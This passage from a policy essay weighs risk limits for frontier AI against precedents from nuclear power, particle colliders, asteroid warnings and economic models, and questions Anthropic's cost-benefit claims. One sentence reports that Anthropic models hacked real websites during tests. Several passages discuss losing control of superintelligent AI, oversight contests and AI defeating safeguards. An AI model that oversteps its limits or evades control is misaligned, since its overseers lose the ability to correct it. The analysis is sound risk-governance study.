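Koessler and colleagues argue that for now a risk threshold should inform decisions but not determine them, mainly because AI risk estimates are so unreliable. They also fear that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates, and whoever sets the limit has to weigh harms against benefits and safety costs. Their conclusion is sensible, but under their sample threshold, the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not increase by more than a certain number of percentage points. The total likelihood has no limit, which is the problem with limiting only marginal risk.

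Campos and colleagues propose a stricter link between the limit and the safeguards. They pair each measure of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, with a measure of how well the safeguards work. When the model reaches a given score, the safeguards have to reach a corresponding level. Suppose that T is the highest tolerable yearly chance of a disaster, c is the chance without safeguards, and m is the share of disasters that the safeguards prevent. The developer then needs

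c × (1 − m) ≤ T, or m ≥ 1 − T/c.

If T is 1 in 10,000 and a model without safeguards would have a 1 in 100 chance (c) of causing a disaster each year, its safeguards must prevent at least 99% of disasters. If a more capable model raises c to 1 in 10, they must prevent 99.9%. Conversely, if the best available safeguards prevent only 95%, the developer should not build a model for which c is above 1 in 500. Campos and colleagues think frontier AI developers are usually in this last position, because they have few safeguards against the gravest risks and can mainly adjust how capable their models are.

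Estimating c is the hard part. The proposal is to ask panels of experts questions such as which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company by ten percentage points. Their answers may depend on a question's format and the examples it includes, as estimates of extinction risk do, but hacking experts can compare their answers with real attacks.

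Campos and colleagues offer "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure as an illustration of a limit, not a recommendation. A ceiling like this can easily sound strict, even though a 10% yearly chance comes to about 65% over a decade. They also say that until regulators act, companies should publish their own limits and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, so a company would have to explain why its limit was looser than the one for a chemical plant.

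### Guarantees as well as probabilities

Regulators of reactors and aircraft use probabilities, but they also require deterministic guarantees, which means showing that a system stays safe in a specified emergency, however unlikely. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found both methods in each.

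A nuclear operator, for example, must assume that a major pipe breaks, the reactor loses coolant, and the worst possible failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The remaining equipment must still prevent damage to the core. An aircraft manufacturer must show that a plane can climb safely after an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. The test is pass or fail, and the manufacturer cannot pass it by arguing that engines almost never fail at that moment.

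Probability estimates and pass-or-fail guarantees cover each other's weaknesses. An analyst can miss a route to disaster or underestimate its probability. A guarantee still holds if the estimate was wrong, but it covers only the emergencies that someone thought to specify. At Three Mile Island, equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that was hard to predict with the older pass-or-fail analysis, which led the industry to use probabilities more.

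Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI. Developers would have to model how their systems could cause harm, independent experts would audit those risk models, and regulators would compare the results with a limit before allowing a release. Developers would also have to provide guarantees against the worst outcomes, which nobody can yet do for the most capable systems. Engineers design a reactor part by part, whereas developers train an AI model on data and cannot fully explain how it works. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI that is provably safe. Feakins and colleagues are more doubtful, and expect that it will be hard to prove mathematically how neural networks as large as today's will behave.

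Regulators could still ask for narrower guarantees about the ordinary equipment around a model, such as proof that the model cannot reach the internet from a test machine or that operators can cut its power. These guarantees would not show that the model is safe, but they would not depend on anyone's estimate of its intentions.

### The objection that AI has no safety record

Engineers largely understand how reactors and aircraft fail, and both industries have decades of operating records. AI has neither advantage. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, especially for frontier systems, whose abilities change with the prompts and tools people give them. A ceiling of 1 in a million may be pointless if nobody can tell whether a system's risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 100.

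Defenders of a ceiling can reply that nuclear regulators also began without much of a record. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed limiting accidents according to their frequency and the amount of radioactive iodine they released. In 1973 US regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents should be rarer than 1 in a million per reactor-year. The Reactor Safety Study did not give the US industry a method for estimating such frequencies until 1975. Experience could hardly have tested the limits anyway, because a country with 100 reactors, each exactly at the NRC's target for core damage, would expect one such accident per century.

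The history shows that a society can choose a limit before it has the data, but not that anyone can check compliance without data. Nuclear analysts estimated risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which they could test individually. Nobody has equivalent figures for the parts of a neural network. The NRC also left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. The nuclear precedent is therefore weakest where AI regulators would need it most, since many of the AI catastrophes that people fear involve a terrorist or an AI system that is actively trying to defeat the safeguards.

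But a regulator does not need a precise estimate to see that a risk may be over the limit. The NRC compares its objectives with the mean of the possible values, so a little doubt about a reassuring estimate can decide the verdict, as it could with Anthropic's August rating. If a regulator sees even a 2% probability that the yearly chance of extinction is really 1%, the mean is at least

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 a year,

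which is twice the British limit for individual risk. To get below 1 in 10,000, the regulator would have to be at least 99% sure that the 1% estimate is wrong. A sceptic can object that this reasoning would block any new technology for which somebody imagines a disaster. The regulator does need a reason to take the pessimistic estimate seriously, and for AI the reason would be that many people who build the systems, and many who study them, hold such views.

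The effect of a strict ceiling then depends largely on who has the burden of proof. British chemical companies must show that their risks are as low as reasonably practicable. If AI developers similarly had to show that their risks were below the ceiling, the rule would in effect ban the most capable systems until methods of estimating the risk improved. If regulators instead had to prove that a developer was above the ceiling, they might never be able to enforce it.

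## The case for ignoring very small risks, and the asteroid example

A developer that has to prove its risk is low needs to know how much proof is enough. Testing can't reduce the chance of a catastrophe to zero, so some people want a de minimis floor, far below the ceiling on acceptable risk, under which nobody has to reduce a risk or justify it. Britain's "broadly acceptable" band, below 1 in a million a year, comes close, although operators within it must still take reasonable precautions. Anthropic implied that its models were above such a floor when it called their risks "not negligible", but it did not say where the floor was.

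### Why have a floor

The practical argument for ignoring very small risks is that regulators have limited time and information. An inspector who spends a month on a one-in-a-billion hazard cannot spend that month on a one-in-a-thousand hazard. A floor, meaning a probability below which risks are ignored, is a shortcut for regulators who cannot weigh every risk. They would not need one if their time and information were unlimited.

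There is also a worry that remote possibilities of vast harm would otherwise dominate every decision. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, made a crude estimate of how many future lives the destruction of the Earth would prevent. If 10 billion people were alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, the total would be

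10^10 × 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^17 lives.

If extinction counts as 100 quadrillion deaths, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is as bad, in expectation, as 100,000 certain deaths. Nobody can prove that a new paint or a chess program has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending the world, so a government that multiplied probability by harm in this way might spend all its time on such risks and never address road safety. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth seems to outweigh the money.

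Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes from such cases that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Another of the cases is the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...,

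which has no limit. A player who cared only about expected winnings would pay everything they owned for one game, and half the time would win $2. With a floor of one in a million, only the first 19 tosses count, and the game is worth $19.

This gives a sensible answer, but it depends on how the player divides up the possibilities. Each outcome from the twentieth toss onwards has a chance below one in a million, but the chance that the game lasts at least 20 tosses is 1 in 524,288, which is above the floor. So the player ignores these outcomes when listing them separately but has to consider them when grouping them.

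It is also unclear where the floor should be. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying on any given day and ignores it. But people's indifference to a small chance of their own death is a poor guide to which extinction risks to ignore, because extinction would kill so many more people.

### Other ways to draw the line

Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, defends ignoring some risks based on how abnormal the event would be, rather than how improbable. An event's abnormality is roughly how much explanation it would call for if it happened. A lottery ticket has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, but if it wins, nobody needs to explain why that ticket won and not another. If a sound bridge collapsed on a calm day, engineers would look for a cause. Smith's theory would therefore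 let people ignore the possibility of the collapse but not of the lottery win, even if the collapse were more probable.

This approach avoids the grouping problem. "The bridge collapses or the dam bursts" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two events, so combining risks that people may ignore individually never produces one that they must consider. This is also a weakness, because the chance of at least one of a thousand abnormal failures could be quite high, and most people would want to know that. The approach may not help AI developers much either. Anthropic's models have already hacked real websites during tests, so more misbehaviour of that kind would hardly need a special explanation, though a takeover still would.

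Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues instead that evidence is often too coarse to support a definite figure for a very improbable outcome, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round the probability down to zero. The argument works best where there is some reason to think the true probability is tiny, as with the world-ending chess program. If the evidence cannot distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-thousand chance, as may be the case with frontier AI, rounding down to zero would assume without support that the risk is tiny.

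### Objections to any floor

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a floor either leads people to ignore things they should not, including the certainty that someone will die, or is unusable by ordinary people with limited information. If a machine is certain to kill one of 2 million people, chosen at random, each person's risk is 1 in 2 million, which is below a one-in-a-million floor. Someone who checks the risks person by person would ignore all of them and accept a certain death. To avoid this, they would have to find and add up all the related risks before applying the floor, but the main reason to have a floor was to save that effort.

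Lundgren and Stefánsson also describe an analyst who has to rank paints for a playground by their health risks. Two paints are identical except that one has an additional, very small chance of harming a child. If that chance is below the floor, the analyst has to rank the paints as equal, even though one is safer in one case and at least as safe in all the others. Smith's reply, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, outlines ways to modify the theory. A simple repair for any floor is to let the ignored risks break ties. The tie-break would decide between the paints only if they cost the same, because a saving of one cent on the riskier paint would still outweigh the ignored risk.

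A sharp cutoff also makes tiny differences in probability matter too much. If the floor is one in a million, a 1.01-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as about 8,000 expected deaths, while a 0.99-in-a-million chance counts as none. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that it is hard to do better. Every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features:

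- It may be reckless, recommending that people give up any sure benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous one.
- It may be timid, allowing people to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
- It may deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Ignoring risks below some probability floor is one way of being timid. The objections to such a floor suggest treating it as a convenience for busy officials rather than a moral truth. They are not decisive, because the alternatives also have serious faults.

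A floor may also change less than its supporters expect. According to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading priority. With AI, a floor may have less effect mainly because few estimates fall below it. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 works out to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is 50 times a one-in-a-million floor. Of the estimates compared with the British bands, only the public's answer in the 1-in-X format falls below that floor.

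### The division problem

A developer could get under a floor by dividing its activities into small enough pieces. Suppose that regulators ignore any release of an AI system with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and that companies make 10,000 releases just at that level, counting updates and specialised versions. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

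1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%.

Each release passes, but few people would call their combined risk negligible. A company could even make a failing release pass by splitting it into smaller updates that each pass.

The combined risk from 10,000 such releases is at most one per cent, and it could be lower because the risks may overlap. If all the systems shared a single possible flaw and would cause a catastrophe in exactly the same circumstances, the total would stay at one in a million. The real figure would lie between the two, and a regulator that looked only at single releases would not know where.

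The time span also matters when a risk is repeated. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) consider repeated attempts to control very advanced AI, where any one failure would be permanent. They suggest measuring safety by the "control half life", the time until the chance of still being in control falls to 50%. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the half life is about 693,000 attempts. At 10,000 attempts a year, that is about 69 years, which is shorter than many people's lifetimes.

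The remedy is to apply the floor to the industry's total risk. If society is willing to ignore a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe from the whole industry, and expects 10,000 releases a year, each release may carry a risk of at most 1 in 10 billion. No developer could demonstrate a risk that low. An industry-wide floor would be defensible, but for now hardly any powerful system could fall below the limit it implies for each release.

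Small contributions to safety add up in the same way. A researcher might have only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. If a million researchers all ignored such small chances, they could give up substantial protection.

### "Below regulatory concern"

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to set a floor for radiation, and part of its policy dealt with the division problem. In a statement on 3 July 1990, it proposed exempting uses of radioactive material that gave nobody more than 10 millirem a year, a few per cent of the natural background dose. On the NRC's assumptions, that dose carried a yearly risk of fatal cancer of about 5 in a million. For consumer products and other widely distributed materials, the limit was 1 millirem a year, because one person might encounter many of them. The NRC also capped the combined dose to everyone exposed to a single practice.

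The policy was fairly careful on paper, but it failed within a year. It would have allowed ordinary landfills to take up to 30% of the radioactive waste from commercial nuclear plants. Some states accepted this, but Maine, Minnesota, Vermont, Iowa and Pennsylvania banned it. The watchdog group Public Citizen, 28 other groups and the state of Maine sued the NRC, arguing partly that the public had had no chance to comment on a draft.

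The public meetings also caused resentment. After one in Atlanta in September 1990, Greenpeace Action (1990) complained to the NRC that hotel security staff had behaved in a "very unprofessional and threatening" way. This is one side's account, but opponents who feel threatened at a meeting are unlikely to come away believing that officials care about their safety.

The name made matters worse. Critics called "below regulatory concern" "linguistic detoxification". In a February letter, the NRC (1991) replied that the phrase came from a law Congress passed in 1985. That was true, but people worried about a landfill near their homes still heard that the waste was beneath the concern of the agency responsible for protecting them. The phrase conveyed the agency's verdict but not the dose or the risk, which readers could have judged for themselves.

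A better name would probably not have saved the policy, because the nuclear industry would have saved money while people near the landfills bore a risk they had not chosen and had little chance to discuss. People tend to reject such risks even when the probability is low. Later in 1991 the NRC suspended the policy indefinitely, and in 1992 Congress revoked the 1990 statement and an earlier one from 1986. The NRC (1993) formally withdrew both the following August. An AI company that called its risks negligible would invite the same reaction, particularly if it had chosen the floor itself.

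### Compton's three in a million

Nuclear waste could at worst have harmed a limited number of people, but physicists working on the atomic bomb during the Second World War considered whether it might ignite the air or the oceans and destroy all life. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, discussed the danger with the writer Pearl Buck for a magazine article in 1959. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth were more than about three in a million, and that the calculation came out "slightly less".

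About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of ending humanity meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, that conflicts with accepting even a three-in-a-million chance. Kent notes that the figure seems to have caused no controversy in 1959.

The number was almost certainly baseless. In their 1946 report, the physicists gave no numerical probability. They argued that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so a chain reaction could not sustain itself. Where they were unsure of a value, they assumed the most dangerous one. But they admitted a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, wrote in the 1970s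 that ignition was "simply impossible". When Kent asked him about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

Later writers have also miscopied the odds. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* both give one in three million. Engels and colleagues, who call the story "apocryphal", give three in 100,000.

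| Source | Figure | In the 1-in-X format |
|---|---|---|
| Buck's article | 3 in a million | 1 in 333,000 |
| Horgan and the Guardian | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 3 million |
| Engels and colleagues | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |

The highest version is 90 times the lowest. "Three in a million" and "one in three million" sound alike, and a reader with no feel for such small numbers is unlikely to notice the switch. Tiny probabilities should be published in two formats, so that a mistake in one is easier to spot.

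### How safe is a particle collider?

The question came up again in 1999, before a collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. A few people feared that it would create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would turn all the matter they touched into more strangelets and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also noted that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars do not keep turning into strange matter.

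Kent describes how two groups turned these observations into upper bounds on the chance of a catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years. One group used the rate at which stars explode and arrived at 2 in 100 million. The other used the survival of the Moon and, depending on its assumptions, got bounds from 1 in 100,000 down to 2 in 100 billion. An upper bound is not an estimate, and everything in both analyses was consistent with a true risk of zero. Kent's complaint was that the physicists presented the bounds as reassuring in themselves. With 6 billion people alive at the time, they allowed for a large number of expected deaths:

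- 2/100,000,000 × 6 billion = 120 for the first group's main bound
- 1/100,000 × 6 billion = 60,000 for the second group's most cautious bound.

Kent thought the collider would never have won approval if it were certain to kill 120 people, so a 2-in-100-million risk of killing everyone, which also amounts to an expected 120 deaths, should not have won approval either. Alvaro de Rujula, who belonged to the first group and led a safety panel for the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But anyone who rejects the multiplication needs another way to account for how many people would die, and the bounds alone did not provide one.

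The physicists also made a mistake about division. The first group wrote that its bound showed it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million periods of ten years. If each carried the maximum risk of 2 in 100 million, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be

1 − (1 − 0.00000002)^50,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The second group's first draft described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the group removed the phrase, improved the calculation and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek new approval based on the revised version.

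To find a better limit, Kent turned to British rules on the disposal of nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing some risks until they were below 1 in a million a year. An accident of the kind the rules covered might kill about five people. For the same number of expected deaths, the limit on killing 6 billion people would be

(1/1,000,000) × (5/6,000,000,000) ≈ 10^-15 a year,

or about one in a quadrillion. Including future generations would lower it to about 10^-22.

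These numbers have the same weakness as the 1-in-800-billion limit for extinction derived from Britain's chemical-plant rules, because both extend a rule about small accidents to the end of the world. One in a million was also the level at which operators could stop trying to reduce a risk. Kent's 10^-15 is therefore better understood as the level below which a risk needs no further reduction than as the highest acceptable risk. The collider's benefits could justify a somewhat larger risk, as Kent partly accepts. No safety argument is likely to be reliable enough to support such a figure anyway. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent warned that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible" when the whole world is at stake.

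Kent's advice about procedure has held up better. Societies should agree on acceptable limits well before anyone wants to run an experiment, and people with no stake in it should take part in the debate. The earlier paper also recommends appointing one group to argue that the experiment is safe and another to look for flaws in that argument.

### A Compton constant for AI

Engels and colleagues, who include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, want AI researchers to estimate a comparable figure for the probability that humans lose control of superintelligent AI, which they call the "Compton constant". Tegmark said in the Guardian that companies building superintelligence must take responsibility for calculating it rigorously.

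Publishing such a calculation would be better than publishing an unexplained "low", because outsiders could check the steps. But the physicists could show that burning air loses energy too quickly to keep burning, and nobody knows of a comparable law that would stop an AI system from escaping control. Engels and colleagues propose basing the calculation on contests in which weaker AI systems try to supervise stronger ones, and they acknowledge that their own contests are simplified. This would give a forecast, not a physical bound, and the forecast would depend on the contests resembling reality. It would also come from companies with products to sell, so Kent's advice about independent experts would apply.

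### Asteroids and the Torino Scale

Asteroid policy has advantages that AI policy lacks. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact from observations that anyone can check, and they agreed on thresholds for action before they needed them.

The Torino Scale, which astronomers adopted at a meeting in Turin in 1999, rates a possible impact from 0 to 10 based on its probability and energy. Level 0 is a de minimis category for objects that will almost certainly miss or are too small to do damage. Larger objects leave level 0 at a lower probability, so the category accounts for severity in a way that a single probability cutoff would not.

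The first version of the scale tended to alarm people about asteroids that astronomers soon ruled out as threats. In 2005 they revised the descriptions without changing the calculation.

| Levels | Heading in 1999 | Heading from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (white) | Events having no likely consequences | No hazard |
| 1 (green) | Events meriting careful monitoring | Normal |
| 2–4 (yellow) | Events meriting concern | Meriting attention by astronomers |
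| 5–7 (orange) | Threatening events | Threatening |
| 8–10 (red) | Certain collisions | Certain collisions |

The most useful change was at levels 2 to 4. The old heading called for concern without specifying whose, while the new one makes astronomers responsible. The new descriptions also state that further observations will most likely return the object to level 0. The nuclear regulators had used "concern" to reassure people and the astronomers had used it to warn them, but in both cases the word described how to feel instead of what would happen next.

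International bodies use separate thresholds to decide when to act. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which brings together the world's space agencies, considers how to deflect an asteroid.

| Action | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
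| Start planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |
| Start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |

### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

The network issued its first warning in January 2025. A NASA-funded telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 late the previous year, and early calculations gave it a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) reports that the network notified the United Nations' space office two days after the chance passed 1%. The asteroid was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and reached level 3 on the Torino Scale.

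The chance kept rising and peaked at 3.1%, according to The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*. Within about a week of that February 2025 peak, it had fallen to a few thousandths of one per cent, and the asteroid returned to level 0.

It is normal for the estimated chance of an impact to rise and then suddenly fall. At first, astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere within a long strip of space, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that strip that the Earth takes up. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if all parts of the strip were equally likely, a strip 1.3 million kilometres long would mean a chance of about 1%. The asteroid's path stays the same, but new observations shorten the strip. If they shorten it to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the Earth is outside the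 strip, the chance drops to almost nothing.

News readers who saw the number triple could easily have concluded that the danger was growing. A good way to prevent this is to tell people in advance that the chance may well rise before it falls, and to explain why. If astronomers' estimates are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 3% chance of impact will miss, so a later fall to zero does not show that the earlier figure was a false alarm.

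For a time the asteroid also had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. NASA (2026) ruled that out in March 2026, after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid twice in February. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 kilometres from the Moon, and it poses no significant risk to the Earth in 2032 or over the next century.

Estimates of AI risk may never settle in this way. Christiano's one-year figure more than doubled in ten weeks, and no planned observation will show whether it will soon fall to zero. So when an estimate of AI risk changes, people can't assume, as they can with asteroids, that better data will soon bring good news.

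### Protection and permission

Officials use the 1% asteroid threshold to decide when to start protecting people from a natural hazard, whereas a company would use an AI risk threshold to decide when it may create a hazard. The asteroid threshold is therefore not evidence that a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe is acceptable. Nobody decided that a smaller chance of losing a city was worth accepting, and astronomers were already tracking 2024 YR4 well before it reached 1%.

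The two kinds of threshold depend on different trade-offs. If an impact has probability p and would do harm L, a protective step that costs C is worth taking when p × L > C, or p > C/L. Telescope time and warnings are cheap, so a very small chance of impact can justify them. Holding back a new AI system would mean that people lose its benefits, and those who would bear its risk have a claim to be consulted.

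Governments could still copy the asteroid warning system for AI. They could agree that an independent body must notify them when it puts the chance of a catastrophe above a set level, and that they must then start to prepare. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within ten years is above every probability in the asteroid table. But it is one person's judgment, and AI has no equivalent of the shared observations that let several teams calculate an asteroid's path.

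Some people at the collider laboratories suggested another use of asteroids, which Kent calls the "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, perhaps 1 in a billion a year. This is a strict limit by the standards of the AI debate, but Kent rejects the reasoning behind it, because an unavoidable danger does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks a family for permission to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family can say no, even if the driver replies that they run a greater risk of dying from natural causes.

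## The case for weighing risk against benefit, and the example of pandemic research

The family in the taxi would gain only five minutes from the jump. If one of them were bleeding to death and the only hospital lay across the bridge, they might accept the same 1% risk. People who favour weighing risks against benefits conclude that whether a probability is acceptable depends on what people stand to gain.

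On this view, a fixed ceiling may allow a pointless risk just below the limit or forbid a risk just above it that would save many lives. ALARP addresses the first problem by requiring operators to keep reducing risk even below the ceiling, but it doesn't address the second.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones has worked out what this kind of weighing could imply for AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society decides how long to use it. If g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, society should continue as long as

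δ × v ≤ g.

American officials' figures for the value of a life imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If δ is 1%, the expected loss of life from another year of AI is equivalent to 6% of a year's consumption. AI adds 10% in growth, so the extra year is worth having. If δ is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should stop at once. Jones calls both values "completely made up", but they show that the decision can depend on a difference that no forecaster could detect.

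As people get richer, v rises, because another television matters less and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. With δ at 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich they already are. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit that no amount of wealth can exceed. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, then

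v = 6 + ln c when γ = 1, and v = 7c − 1 when γ = 2.

In the first case, v reaches 10 when people consume 55 times as much as today, after 40 years of rapid growth. In the second, it reaches 10 when they consume only 57% more, after four and a half years. By then, society has accepted a total extinction risk of 33% in the first case and 4% in the second.

Jones also considers an AI that carries its whole risk at the moment of launch. Society should launch it if the chance of extinction is below

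1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI, if everyone survives).

When γ is 2, Jones's assumptions make the future without AI worth 325 years of present consumption per person. Growth of 10% a year raises this value to 342, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or about 5%. Even infinite wealth on the first day would raise the value only to 350, because people in rich countries already have most of the well-being that consumption can give them.

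Medical progress changes the result because this limit does not apply to a longer life. Jones supposes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The future with AI is then worth 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

| What a successful AI brings | Highest acceptable one-off risk, γ about 1 | Highest acceptable one-off risk, γ = 2 |
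|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% |

Someone who thinks γ is 2 could therefore move from refusing a 10% risk to accepting it because of a medical forecast. The forecast is speculative, and the 29% limit applies only if society cannot get the same cures more safely, either from less powerful AI or from the same AI a few years later. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until the risk cannot fall further. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of humanity, so anyone who thinks extinction is worse should set lower limits.

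### What it would be worth to remove the risk

The same methods can estimate how much society should pay for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026; first circulated in 2025) considers a planner who wants to maximize total well-being and faces a 10% chance that advanced AI kills everyone immediately. With γ at 1, the planner would give up at least about 70% of the world's consumption, every year forever, to remove that risk. The figure is 87.5% if the economy would grow by 30% a year and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year.

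The planner's sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because the economy is growing fast. After a cut of 87.5%, the remaining eighth of consumption, growing at 30% a year, returns to the original level in about seven years. The figure also measures the value of complete safety, which no one knows how to achieve.

With γ at 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, the planner should not launch the AI unless the immediate risk is below 0.28%. That limit is far stricter than Jones's 4.9%, even though a γ of 1.5 should make the planner more willing to gamble than a γ of 2. The main reason is that the two papers assume different values of life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that a year of life is worth over 400 years of average consumption, while Jones uses six. With Jones's value and Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions, the limit would be about 16%. Two respectable models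 can therefore differ more than fiftyfold because of an assumption that neither paper's headline result mentions. A company or regulator that relies on such a model should publish the value of life it assumes along with its answer.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and the effect of spending. With no weight on future generations, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money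 could do little to reduce it.

These results are also relevant to what a developer has to prove. A system whose benefits exceed its risks may still be a bad choice if the developer could have made it much safer at a reasonable cost. Cost-benefit analysis favours the best available option, so the comparison should include a safer version of the system and a later one.

### Anthropic's "societal cost-benefit test"

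When Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test", it gave no calculation. It listed the good it can do as a leading AI company, in three groups:

- It can steer AI towards especially beneficial uses. It gives nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, for example, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors in the previous four weeks.
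- It can develop safety methods and make them cheap enough for other companies to adopt.
- It can inform the public and advise governments. It supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI.

However, Anthropic acknowledged that it may be helping other developers to build dangerous systems sooner. These developers can train on its models' outputs, learn from its methods, or attract investment because Anthropic has shown that AI makes money. It said it was unclear whether faster progress raises or lowers the overall risk, and called the issue a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its low risk ratings.

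That caveat could decide the result of the test. Suppose the industry has a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year, and Anthropic's participation raises this by a hundredth, to 1.01%. The extra 1 in 10,000 amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year among people now alive, which no discount for nonprofits could outweigh. If Anthropic's safety work instead lowers the industry's risk by a hundredth, the company saves as many lives in expectation. The result therefore depends on whether Anthropic influences safety more than it speeds up development. Anthropic gives examples of its influence on safety but doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

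Anthropic said that it might have to rely more on its account of the benefits if risks rose, and that it did not want to preserve its position no matter what. Both statements are reasonable, but without a number for the risk or the benefit, outsiders cannot tell how far the risk would have to rise before Anthropic failed its own test. Anthropic also chose and applied the test itself, and it profits from the result.

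### Dangerous experiments on viruses

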